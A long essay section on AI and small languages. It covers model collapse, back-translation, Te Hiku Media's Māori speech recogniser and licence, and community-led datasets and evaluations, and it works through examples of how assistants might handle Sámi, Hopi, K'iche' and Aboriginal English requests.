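In May 2026, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argued in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that model collapse first and most severely threatens communities with little data. The paper's claims rest on very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Repeated training on model output makes text worse and less varied | Experiments by others, mostly on controlled datasets or in well-resourced settings |
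| Even a small share of synthetic text makes more data less useful | Theory and some experiments by others |
| Small languages change most when generated text is added | One preliminary test with GPT-2 |
| Small languages will fill up with machine text faster than large ones | Inference |
| Communities may have to publish synthetic text to stay visible | Inference |

The second effect could greatly increase the amount of text needed. In one theoretical model, cutting a trained model's error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, and 100 times as much if a tenth is synthetic. This would put the lower error even further out of reach for a people that can't pay for ten times as much text.

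The GPT-2 test is weak evidence, and Jarvis and colleagues call its result preliminary. They measured how well the model, released in 2019, predicted thousands of sentences in several languages, then added sentences it had generated and measured again. All the languages became easier to predict and more alike, and Swedish and Polish shifted most. But a model's own output is naturally easy for it to predict, and the description doesn't mention training a new model on the mixture, which would be needed to test for collapse. Swedish and Polish are also hardly small languages, although GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English. The number of sentences used also differs between the text and the caption.

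Their inference about speed is more persuasive. How much people write online depends on money and internet access, while machine text is cheap to produce and its volume could roughly follow population. In an invented example, two languages have a million speakers each. Speakers of the first write a million pages a year, speakers of the second write 10,000, and AI adds 100,000 pages to each. Machine text then makes up 9 per cent of the new pages in the first language and 91 per cent in the second. This assumes that people use AI in the second language. If AI writes it badly, most speakers may switch to a larger language, and the machine text will come mainly from outsiders, as it did in Greenland.

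Jarvis and colleagues discuss arguments against their own view. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the most dramatic collapses come from experiments that discard the real data at each step. Other work finds that models can stabilise after a few generations, and enough real data may prevent synthetic text from overwhelming it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it could take trillions of models before anyone noticed collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that this assumes plenty of data, which many languages don't have.

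Repeated learning isn't always harmful. When people pass a language on, each generation makes it a little more regular and easier to learn. But experiments with people find that the language can also lose distinctions unless something restores them. For an Indigenous language, restoring them would depend on speakers who still use the rare forms and write some of them down.

If keeping the real data prevents collapse, storing it is easy for a small language, because a few million words that people wrote before chatbots fit on a memory stick. Developers would still have to identify that text, and automatic detectors are a poor way to do so. Jarvis and colleagues warn that a detector could discard rare but authentic language and keep fluent machine text.

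### When machine-made text helps

Synthetic text has also improved translation for languages with little data, mainly through back-translation. This method works because the machine writes only the source half of each training pair, so the translation model still learns its output from text that people wrote.

Suppose a developer wants a model to translate English into Yup'ik and has plenty of Yup'ik stories but few translations of them. A weaker model translates each Yup'ik sentence into English, perhaps as "the two not want hunting". The developer then trains the new model with that clumsy English as the input and the original Yup'ik as the correct output. Although some of the input is bad English, the new model learns to produce Yup'ik only from real Yup'ik sentences. If the weaker model translated English articles into Yup'ik instead, training on those translations would teach the new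 model to write the weaker model's mistakes. Translating from Yup'ik also suits models' abilities, since they generally read a small language better than they write it.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced back-translation for neural translators in 2016. It raised scores for Turkish-to-English translation, for which they had few translated sentences, by 2.1 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. The synthetic Turkish was machine-translated from English that people had written, so the gain was in writing English. Meta later used the method in *No Language Left Behind* and labelled the synthetic sentences so the model could treat them differently from human-written ones.

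Back-translation needs a fair amount of real text in the small language and a model that can already translate from it tolerably well, and a language with a million tokens of text may have neither. Developers also need test sentences written by people, because a model tested on synthetic text scores well for copying that text's mistakes. The synthetic half should stay inside the training process. It does most harm when someone publishes it without a label, because nobody can then separate it from what speakers wrote.

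A fluent speaker needs to check machine-written text that people will read or that a model will learn to imitate. Checking 2,000 articles at ten minutes each takes about 330 hours, or eight working weeks for one person. Automatic marking can do some of the language checks but, as the Igbo study found, not the cultural ones.

Synthetic text would not be a source on the culture even if its grammar were perfect. Back-translated stories contain what their Yup'ik authors wrote, but an article that a model composes in Yup'ik can draw only on what the model has learned about Yup'ik life, much of which came from outsiders. If developers train on enough of these articles, the next model will reproduce the same ideas in better Yup'ik.

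## What community-led datasets and evaluations have achieved

Better training data for a small language has to come from people who speak it. Supporters of Indigenous authority over data want those speakers to run the work, and often argue that community control produces better tools as well as fairer ones. If it does produce better tools, there should be some evidence of that by now.

In a community-led dataset, the community plans, collects and checks the data and controls what happens to it afterwards. Many other projects only recruit speakers to supply data for a plan that a company or university has already made. Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recogniser is probably the best-documented example of community-led work.

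### How Te Hiku built its recogniser

Tribes in New Zealand's far north set up Te Hiku Media as a radio station more than 30 years ago. In 2013, elders agreed to put the station's archive online, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article by the chip company NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses. Global platforms claim certain rights over whatever people upload, so Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). It holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century, and around 20 Māori radio stations now use it.

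Te Hiku's staff didn't have time to transcribe the archive by hand, so in 2016 they started work on automatic transcription, which required recordings with matching text. Elders came to the station to read phrases aloud, but this produced too little speech, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases. The recordings came to more than 300 hours, about ten times what Meta collected per language from New Testament readings. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for the project and that a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, helped build the transcription service. The project produced the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori (Mahelona and Jones, 2020, *Indigenous ASR*).

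Te Hiku tracks its progress with the word error rate, which is like the character error rate but counts words instead of letters. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent over several versions. In that time, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and Te Hiku switched to a newer model design. The recogniser now handles English too, because many speakers switch between the two languages. NVIDIA reports that the recogniser is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes the two.

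### The version that Te Hiku held back

One version of the speech recogniser lost text whenever a second person started speaking. The staff mostly fixed this, and the word error rate improved. But the language specialists found a different mistake in the new transcripts. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes dropped the *w* and split the word, so *whakamua* ("forward") became *haka mua*, which is meaningless.

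Te Hiku refused to release this version, although its overall score was better. The version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two tense markers, but the specialists were willing to accept that because either word left a grammatical sentence. The word error rate counts *ko* for *kua* as one error and *haka mua* as two, but it doesn't capture that the second mistake affects how the station's own tribes speak.

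The team suspected the cause was 930 hours of English they had added, in which the sound *h* is usually written with the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of speech in many regional accents from the Kōrero Māori campaign, and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the languages. This solved the problem well enough for release, and the word error rate fell further.

A company with a good Māori linguist on staff might have noticed the same mistake, but it is less certain that the company would have delayed a model with a better score for the sake of one region's accent. The specialists at Te Hiku had the expertise to spot the problem and the authority to stop the release. An outside adviser would probably have lacked that authority.

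### Choosing what to measure

Companies often test Māori speech recognition on FLEURS, a benchmark of Wikipedia sentences that people translated and read aloud. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed its Māori as they would assess a student's. They found beginners' grammar, misplaced macrons, and heavy traffic described as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Two of the four speakers had poor pronunciation. Only four sentences mentioned Māori people, and all four were about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

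Te Hiku made its own benchmark, Te Taumata, from interviews, radio and community gatherings.

| | FLEURS (Māori part) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |
| Kind of speech | Translated sentences read aloud | Mostly conversation |

The part of the evaluation data that matters most to Te Hiku contains speech from four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little English. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, told The Spinoff that English is already changing the sound of the language. Te Hiku wants learners to hear and copy the older sound. When a new version of its speech recognition model did better on the elders' speech but slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, Te Hiku accepted the trade-off. A community that mainly wanted captions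 for children's television might have chosen the opposite.

As the recogniser improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. It could also mean that the recogniser was getting worse at transcribing formal Māori read aloud, which some users will need it to do.

The choice of test also makes it hard to compare Te Hiku with commercial systems. ElevenLabs, which sells transcription, gives word error rates on FLEURS of 15.6 per cent for its own Scribe v1, 36.5 for Whisper Large v3 and 42.3 for Gemini Flash 2. Te Hiku's 10 per cent comes from its own test, so it can't be ranked with these. Duncan and colleagues do compare their recogniser with Whisper and with Meta's 2023 speech model on Te Taumata, but any lead there would partly come from the choice of recordings, which are from Te Hiku's archive and, as the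 paper acknowledges, lean towards the Māori of the far north. A fairer test would use recordings that Te Hiku didn't choose. University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a plan for one, which would run the recogniser on recordings from a university archive, including other dialects, chants and songs, and compare the output with human transcripts.

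### A licence for guardians

Te Hiku Media releases its tools under terms based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, anyone who uploads a recording to the transcription service remains the recording's guardian and may share it within their organisation. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the service, and nobody may use it to build Māori datasets or language models. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants to connect other software to Te Hiku's tools must first sign a legally binding agreement that also rules out surveillance, tracking and the mining of Māori data.

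Te Hiku Media does not use an ordinary open licence, though one would be simpler, because it argues that people without resources may be unable to benefit from something that is free to all. If Te Hiku published everything, a large company could use it the same day, but most Māori organisations would lack the resources to do the same.

The agreement binds only those who sign it, so it didn't prevent the scraping of Māori audio for Whisper. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. The ban on building datasets also seems to apply to other Māori, so a tribe that wanted to train its own model on transcripts from the service would presumably need Te Hiku's permission.

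Taiuru has proposed five more licences based on Te Hiku's. Yet in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, he says voice recognition and automatic translation of Māori are colonisation "no matter if by Māori or by tauiwi" (non-Māori). He believes learned elders avoided voice recording because traditional stories warn against it. Te Hiku's elders decided otherwise, and its licence does not address this objection, which is to the technology itself.

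### Other projects that speakers run or join

Masakhane, the African network whose dispute over Jehovah's Witness texts came up earlier, consists mainly of volunteer researchers working on African languages, often their own. Cohere's research lab recruited about 3,000 volunteers around the world for its Aya project. Two newer models come from much smaller teams. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs added Welsh to an existing assistant, and *Pearl-Chat* (Kambale and Sankara, 2026) describes a chatbot the two built in Uganda for Luganda, a language with over 10 million speakers.

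| Project | Who controls the data | What they built | How they tested it | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku | The station, which answers to five tribes | Māori speech recogniser | Own benchmark, and language specialists read the output | Māori stations, and others who accept the licence |
| Masakhane | Its members, who publish openly | Translation benchmarks for over 30 African languages | Automatic scores, with human evaluation for about a third of the languages | Mostly researchers and developers |
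| Aya | Cohere's lab, which published it openly | About 200,000 requests and answers in 65 languages | Volunteers reviewed and edited one another's work | Developers of assistants |
| Jupiter-N | Locai Labs, which published it openly | Assistant with added Welsh | 450 multiple-choice questions | Organisations that can run a large model |
| Pearl-Chat | Its two developers, who published it openly | Small Luganda chatbot | Six questions kept out of training | Anyone, mainly as a demonstration |

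Masakhane is community-led in most respects, because its members choose the problems and check the results. But that community consists of researchers, and no Yoruba or Igbo institution has to approve what they publish. Aya is closer to recruiting contributors for a project than to being led by them. Its volunteers wrote far more about culture than most instruction datasets contain, and some of them coordinated the work in their languages. But they can't withdraw the result or set conditions on its use.

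Jupiter-N is an example of a model trained in a language without that language's speakers running the project. Some of its Welsh training text came from professional translations of parliamentary debates and laws, published by Bangor University. But nearly four fifths of the Welsh training material, by token count, was chat that another model had translated from English, so Jupiter-N may have learned that model's mistakes. After training, it answered 36 of 50 easy science questions correctly in Welsh, up from 27, and 245 of 400 general knowledge questions, up from 224. With so few questions, part of the gain could be chance, and multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model writes. The cultural training material was in English and covered British customs in general.

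Being close to the language doesn't guarantee a good test either. Pearl-Chat has 8.5 million parameters, and about half of its 3.3 million tokens of training text came from the Bible. Its tokenizer suits Luganda well, splitting a ten-word sentence into 16 tokens, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's. But the six test questions are a poor measure of its abilities, because they probably resembled questions from training. Its answers overlapped with the expected ones at 0.98, where 1 means identical, and two people answering the same question rarely agree that closely. Kambale and Sankara checked for exact copies, but that check misses a question that differs by one word.

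A second Māori project suggests that some tools need much less data than Te Hiku gathered. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* calls the project's voice the first AI-generated voice of the Waikato-Maniapoto region. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the developers used less than eight hours of good recordings, when hundreds are typically expected. They gave the model pronunciation rules so that it had less to learn, and they chose a design that runs offline on a local machine so that nobody has to send recordings to a company.

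First Languages AI Reality, a project at the Montreal institute Mila, aims to make speech recognisers for North American Indigenous languages quicker to build. Duncan and colleagues name it as an example of work that puts a community's own goals first, but it seems to have no published error rates yet. McLauchlan (2026), in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, reports on other early work at Mila, where participants in a seven-week course for Indigenous people pitched tools in July 2026, including Portage, a platform for schoolteachers that is trained on cultural knowledge. The tools run locally, inside the communities they are for.

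### When the people pictured do the judging

Communities can also test models that other people built. For *Back to the Communities*, researchers at three British universities worked with 59 people from 19 countries to find out how to judge whether generated images suit a culture. Only two of the 27 earlier studies they reviewed had relied mainly on evaluation by communities. Participants in three online workshops helped design the method and insisted that only members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. The researchers, who came from several continents, therefore started with their own cultures and invited other members to confirm or correct their views.

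The researchers tried the final method with evaluators from eight countries. It combines scores with discussion and reports disagreement instead of averaging it. A single average would have hidden, for example, that French-speaking Swiss evaluators missed errors about central Switzerland. The method starts from the researchers' own views, and people may hesitate to contradict an academic who has already given an opinion. It also takes a lot of work for each culture, and the groups in the trial were countries rather than peoples.

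*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project that used red teaming, in which people deliberately look for requests that make a model produce something harmful. Google DeepMind contracted four universities, in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (India), avoiding capitals and, in India, the largest cities. After workshops on AI safety, students entered prompts, looked at 12 images per prompt from several unnamed models, and explained what was wrong with the harmful ones. Lecturers checked the submissions. The 524 participants supplied 26,139 examples and earned an average of $120 to $150 each.

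The students reported harms that fit no category in standard safety lists, such as images that broke a religious rule, ignored a local custom or contained a bad omen. Some Nigerian participants associated cats with witchcraft, so they objected to a picture of a cat's eye that an outside reviewer would have considered harmless.

Rastogi and colleagues also found more cultural and linguistic variety in these prompts than in those from an earlier open online challenge with 104 contributors. They credit the local, participatory approach, but the students also received training and regular feedback that encouraged them to draw on their own lives and write longer, more complex prompts. This coaching could have produced much of the difference even with students from elsewhere.

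Each example records what one student thought was harmful and one lecturer accepted, so the dataset is more useful for finding possible harms than for estimating how many people in Kano would agree. The regional label doesn't always mean that the student belonged to the people pictured. One prompt from Punjab asked for sacrificial rites performed by people of Jharkhand, a state some 1,000 kilometres away with a large Indigenous population. The student may have come from Jharkhand, or may have been testing a stereotype about somebody else.

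PLACES gave local people real influence over what counts as harm, but Google designed the project and decides who may see the images. The work was also unpleasant, and at the Punjab university, the only one whose budget included a counsellor, about 39 per cent of students used the counselling.

### Language data as a commons

In a data commons, a community decides together who may use its data, on what terms, and how benefits return to its members. This would be a middle course between publishing all the data and withholding it. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group that works on data governance, held a meeting on the idea in New York on 22 September 2026. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that UNESCO published the conclusions in October, and that they call for Indigenous peoples to have decision-making power from the earliest stages of designing a system,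 and for lasting support in money, skills and relationships.

The same three organisations have set up an incubator for Indigenous language and cultural data, which will give five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of training and mentoring. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes the goal as stronger proposals, which the teams will present to possible funders at the end. The incubator prepares projects for funding, so it will be some time before anyone can judge the datasets. AIthropology Lab points out that neither the meeting nor the incubator binds anyone, and that a technology company is helping to convene a discussion about the terms on which companies may use such data.

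### Money, speakers and other people's software

Few peoples could copy Te Hiku, which started with decades of recordings in a language with a settled spelling and received research funding from New Zealand's government. RNZ, the national broadcaster, also agreed to supply old radio recordings. About 71,000 people speak Māori fluently, yet only two or three specialists at Te Hiku review each new version. One person has to write each transcript and a senior expert has to check it. For a language with 50 elderly speakers, that work would take time they could spend teaching children.

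Volunteers can fill some of the gap, as they did for Masakhane and Aya. But when a project publishes their work openly, companies may earn money from it while the people who wrote it get nothing. Paying contributors, as PLACES did, is fairer, but whoever pays usually sets the plan.

Community projects also depend on large firms' technology, to varying degrees. Te Hiku uses NVIDIA's free software and trained its bilingual recogniser from scratch on eight NVIDIA processors in its own building, so it didn't have to hand over any recordings. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a planned network that would let Māori organisations keep their data on Māori-run servers. Assistants are harder to build independently, because almost no community could afford to train a good one from scratch. Anyone who adapts an existing model, as Locai Labs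 did, also inherits whatever it learned from outsiders.

Companies can improve their tools without giving up control. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, called it unacceptable that global companies still lagged in Māori pronunciation. In July 2026, Tukaki reported in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* that Google had worked with the Māori Language Commission, a public body, to improve Maps' pronunciation of Māori names. If the new pronunciation is good, expert advice was enough for that task.

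None of these projects changed only who made the decisions while keeping the recordings and model design the same. If Te Hiku's recogniser does better than Whisper on Māori, that could be because it has a larger collection of speech or focuses on two languages instead of dozens. The episode of the *wh* sound comes closest to a controlled comparison, since one organisation had two versions of one model and its specialists' veto led to the better one. It supports the claim that community authority can improve a tool, at least where a community has its own experts. No comparable case exists yet for how an assistant portrays a people.

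## How an assistant should answer about, and in, a small culture's language

Te Hiku's language specialists could hold back a model they thought was wrong. Most people will go on using general assistants, and nobody from a small culture checks each answer those assistants give. The quality of those answers depends on small choices about what to name, what to leave out and how sure to sound. Four invented requests show where these choices arise.

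### A bedtime story for a Sámi boy

A parent in Tromsø asks an assistant for a bedtime story for Ánte, a six-year-old Sámi child who has become afraid of the dark. In a generic story, Ánte would see a monster that turns out to be a coat on a hook. That's a decent story, and a parent who mentioned being Sámi only in passing might want nothing more.

A tokenistic answer would keep the coat but hang it in a *lavvu*, a Sámi tent, with the northern lights overhead and a wise grandfather who sings a joik to drive the monster away. This is templated localization again, and it ignores that Ánte lives in a city. It also overlooks disagreement among the Sámi about joik. Many followers of Laestadianism, a Lutheran revival movement with deep roots in Sámi areas, have regarded it as sinful, and Ánte's real grandfather might object to it too.

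A better answer could start from the winter dark in Tromsø, where the sun doesn't rise from late November to mid-January. Ánte decides to stay awake until the dark goes away in the morning, but at breakfast it is still there. His aunt Risten drives a city bus and takes him along on the early route. She speaks Sámi to him, he mostly answers in Norwegian, and by the last stop he is counting street lamps in both languages.

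This plot wouldn't make sense in Ohio, but only a little of it is about being Sámi, which seems right for a story about the dark. The story assumes the family speaks some North Sámi at home, so the assistant should say so afterwards and offer to change it. Another family might speak Lule Sámi or only Norwegian, and a family that herds reindeer may well want reindeer in the story. The assistant can learn more from the parent's reply than from the label "Sámi", though conversation doesn't always make a model's answers fit the person better.

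If the assistant put Aunt Risten and her bus in every story it wrote for Sámi families, she would become a cliché too. A parent who sees only one story can't notice the repetition, so the developer has to read many of them.

### A question about the Hopi Snake Dance

A user might ask what happens in the Snake Dance of the Hopi, a people of Arizona. Around 1900, the dance drew crowds of tourists, and outsiders photographed and described it in detail. Hopi villages have since closed it to most visitors. A large model has therefore probably learned a lot about the dance, mostly from outsiders whom the Hopi would no longer admit.

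A generic answer would describe the ceremony as a Native American tradition that honours nature. A tokenistic one would add drums, feathers and a mystical bond with snakes. The most detailed answer could be the worst if the assistant retold an old ethnographer's account of the private rites in the present tense, as though the account were reliable and the rites open to all.

A better answer might read: "The Snake Dance is a Hopi ceremony associated with rain. Part of it traditionally took place in public, in August. Other parts belong to the religious societies that perform it, and Hopi villages don't admit most outsiders. Visitors wrote most of the detailed descriptions over a century ago. I've left out what they reported about the private rites." The assistant could then offer to explain how tourism led the villages to impose restrictions, or suggest books by Hopi writers. It could also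 mention the Hopi Cultural Preservation Office, though the staff would have little time for other work if every curious user wrote to them.

The last sentence of the sample answer matters because an assistant that claimed not to know the details would be lying. In its constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic lets Claude decline part of a task without giving reasons but wants it to be open about not helping.

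Leaving out the private rites seems the better default, since most users lose little by it. One objection is that this protects nobody, because the old accounts are already in libraries and on the web. Anthropic lists free availability among the factors in how much weight a possible harm deserves. But supporters of Indigenous authority hold that a restriction still applies after a leak, and an assistant can spread the details much further than a library book does. A historian who asks what a particular ethnographer wrote in the 1890s has a stronger case for a full answer.

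The user might also say that he is Hopi. The assistant can't check this, and being Hopi doesn't by itself entitle someone to the knowledge held by initiated members, who don't need to get it from an assistant. A Hopi user who grew up far away probably needs help finding relatives or a teacher more than a tourist's account.

### A clinic notice in K'iche'

A receptionist at a clinic in California asks an assistant to translate "Stop taking the tablets if you get a rash, and phone us" into K'iche'. The language had the lowest overall score in the Inter-American Development Bank's tests, and nobody seems to have published scores for the newest models.

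A generic answer would supply a K'iche' sentence with no warning that it might be wrong. If the sentence left out the word "stop", the receptionist couldn't tell, and a patient might keep taking the tablets. A tokenistic answer would put a K'iche' greeting above a notice in Spanish.

A better answer would explain that the assistant's K'iche' isn't reliable enough for medical instructions and that a qualified interpreter should translate them. It would then help with what it does well, such as splitting the instructions into short sentences and asking whether "phone us" means the same day. Some K'iche' speakers read only Spanish, or don't read at all, so it could also suggest a recording by a fluent speaker.

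Other requests involving K'iche' call for other responses, depending mainly on who could catch a mistake.

| Request | Who could catch a mistake | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday message to a grandmother | The grandmother | A draft, with a warning that it may contain errors |
| An English version of a letter in K'iche' | The user, by asking the writer | The gist, with unclear passages marked |
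| A notice about medicine | Nobody, before a patient acts on it | Help for a human translator, but no finished text |
| An encyclopedia article | Fluent readers, if they see it before learners and web crawlers do | An outline for someone who writes K'iche' |

A warning that points to the doubtful word would be more useful than the same warning under every answer, which users would soon stop reading. This only works if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the sentences it rates as 80 per cent likely to be correct are correct. A developer could test this by having a model rate several hundred of its own K'iche' sentences and having speakers mark them. The Igbo study suggests that models judge language much better than culture, so an assistant's doubts about its grammar may deserve more trust than its certainty about a custom.

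### An email about sorry business

In Aboriginal English, which many Aboriginal Australians speak, "sorry business" means mourning and the duties that follow a death. It can involve many more people than the immediate family. A worker asks an assistant to tidy up a message to a manager.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Hi Karen, cant come in thurs fri, got sorry business back home. Back monday |
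| Generic | Dear Karen, I am writing to inform you that I will be unable to attend work on Thursday and Friday due to a family bereavement. I will return on Monday. |
| Tokenistic | Hi Karen, I won't be in on Thursday or Friday, as my mob and I have sorry business to carry out on Country. I'll be back on Monday. |
| Better | Hi Karen, I can't come in on Thursday or Friday. I've got sorry business back home. I'll be back on Monday. |

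The generic version is correct English but gives Karen worse information. She might take "family bereavement" to mean that a close relative died, and refuse leave when she learns otherwise. The tokenistic version adds "mob" (family or community) and "Country" (ancestral land), which are real Aboriginal English words that the worker didn't use. The better version corrects only the spelling and punctuation, so the message still sounds like the worker. The assistant could separately explain the term in a line, in case Karen doesn't know it.

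Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured how often such wording survives. They had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English, following three different instructions. They counted how many expressions from a list of 108, such as "do the needful" and "lah", disappeared.

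| Instruction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Make the text more professional and grammatically correct | 11.56% |
| Improve clarity and grammar | 9.34% |
| Improve clarity and grammar but preserve cultural voice and regional expressions | 8.21% |

The estimated loss across all three instructions was 10.26 per cent. Asking the models to preserve regional expressions cut the loss by 29 per cent compared with asking for professional English.

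These averages make the problem look smaller than it was. Navneet and colleagues say they excluded texts that contained none of the listed expressions, but they found only 624 expressions in the 1,490 texts, and their averages seem to cover every text. The request for professional English removed 53.1 per cent of the expressions. If the preservation instruction also cut that figure by 29 per cent, more than a third of the expressions would still disappear.

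The models removed expressions of politeness, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", most often, deleting 71.5 per cent of them compared with 37.1 per cent of local vocabulary. Asking Mistral 7B to preserve local expressions raised its rate of what the researchers call false preservation, where a word stays but its meaning is lost, from 8 to 23 per cent. For example, a rewrite might keep "kindly" but lose the respect for a superior that it conveys in Indian English. Qwen3 8B lost the fewest expressions, but its rewrites strayed furthest from the meaning of the originals, so keeping more expressions doesn't guarantee a good edit. No speakers of these varieties judged the results.

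In a trial on 200 texts, making the models copy the listed expressions cut the loss by 47 per cent. This protects only the expressions on the list, so someone who knew that "sorry business" mattered would have to add it.

Writers may also want these expressions removed. An Indian engineer applying to a firm in Texas might ask for professional English to remove "kindly revert". The engineer should decide, since replacing the phrase changes the tone but not the facts. The assistant should keep "sorry business" unless the worker asks otherwise, because replacing it changes what Karen learns.

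### Should an assistant say "we"?

An assistant can write about a culture as a member would ("we") or as an outsider would ("the Sámi believe"). When an assistant writes as an outsider, it can irritate Sámi readers by describing their own relatives to them as if those relatives were foreign.

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, June 2026) audited which voice models use by default. Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered the same 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries, including India, Turkey and the United States. Two Llama models, one of which had also written a third of the answers, then judged whether each answer took an insider's stance, generalised about a group, or sounded human, for instance by expressing empathy.

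Most answers in the audit took an outsider's stance. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, took an insider's stance more often than the other two models, but it also generalised the most. Stance and generalising were largely unrelated across the audit, so making a model sound like an insider won't by itself stop it from stereotyping. Insider-sounding answers were also more likely to be emotional, validating or empathetic in tone. Pawar and colleagues warn that a warm tone may lead people to think an answer reflects cultural knowledge it lacks.

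The link between stance and tone may come partly from wording, since a phrase like "I understand how frustrating that is" can count as evidence of both. The smaller Llama model judged both, and it had also written some of the answers. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, and people on an English-language forum about India are not representative of Indians in general. The audit therefore shows which voice these models tend to use, but not which one serves a small people better.

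The main argument against an assistant saying "we" about a culture is that it's false, since an assistant has no relatives and didn't grow up anywhere. Anthropic wants Claude never to create a false impression of itself, but it doesn't treat role-play as lying, because both sides know the statements aren't sincere. A novelist can therefore ask for a Sámi narrator, and a learner can practise ordering coffee from an imaginary Sámi waiter.

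This exception deals with whether the user is deceived, not with whether the people portrayed agreed. If a tourism company offered a chatbot called "Máret, your Sámi guide", Sámi people could object to the company inventing a Sámi woman's opinions, even if every user knew that Máret was software. A Sámi institution that commissioned such a guide, and could switch it off, would have a much better claim to let it say "we".

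Some languages require speakers to specify whether "we" includes the listener. In Māori, when the group has three or more people, *tātou* includes the listener and *mātou* doesn't. An assistant explaining a Māori custom to a Māori user would claim to belong to the user's group if it used *tātou*, and to a group that excludes the user if it used *mātou*.

The assistant doesn't usually need "we" or "they". The sentence "Some Laestadian families don't joik" identifies who holds the view, and a Sámi reader can agree or disagree with it without feeling like an outsider.

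### What the developers' published rules leave open

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version rests on five values, including faithfulness to what people intend and minimising harm.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both cover the K'iche' notice fairly well, because writing bad K'iche' with confidence would break them. Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to admit when it doesn't know something. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of.

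The rules also apply to the email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. That would rule out both assuming that the worker wants to sound like a head office and insisting that the engineer keep "kindly revert". The revision also adds several pages on using memories and past conversations, which Mowshowitz summarises as adjusting to the user without overgeneralising. For example, an assistant that remembers a user is Sámi should be able to recommend snow tyres without mentioning reindeer.

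Stereotypes in fiction are harder to address with honesty rules, since a bedtime story makes no sincere claims. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid making people's views more alike, and to present several perspectives where there is no moral or factual consensus. This supports acknowledging the dispute over joik, but it is little help in deciding how many reindeer a story can include before it becomes a stereotype.

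The largest gap, as the Snake Dance shows, is a people's collective authority over its own knowledge. Anthropic's list of values for Claude to weigh includes individual privacy, access to information and the protection of vulnerable groups, but not this authority, although Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete. Where neutrality isn't possible, the company aims for judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can accept. The result depends on whether the relevant stakeholders are Claude's users, very few of whom are Hopi, or the people whose ceremony it is, nearly all of whom are. OpenAI's new default of following relevant social norms raises the same problem, because a user in Berlin and a Hopi elder may have different norms about what an outsider can ask.

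Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example about a closed ceremony would cover a difficult case, and developers could ask Hopi or other Indigenous reviewers to help write it. Who writes the rules matters because, as Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, particular groups of people write AI constitutions, and the resulting models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives.

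Published rules also describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), a study of 300,000 conversations, acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might emerge in them.

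### When declining shuts people out

Declining helps when a mistake or disclosure would hurt someone outside the conversation and the user can get better help elsewhere. Both conditions hold for the clinic notice on an ordinary weekday and, for most users, for the private rites of the Snake Dance.

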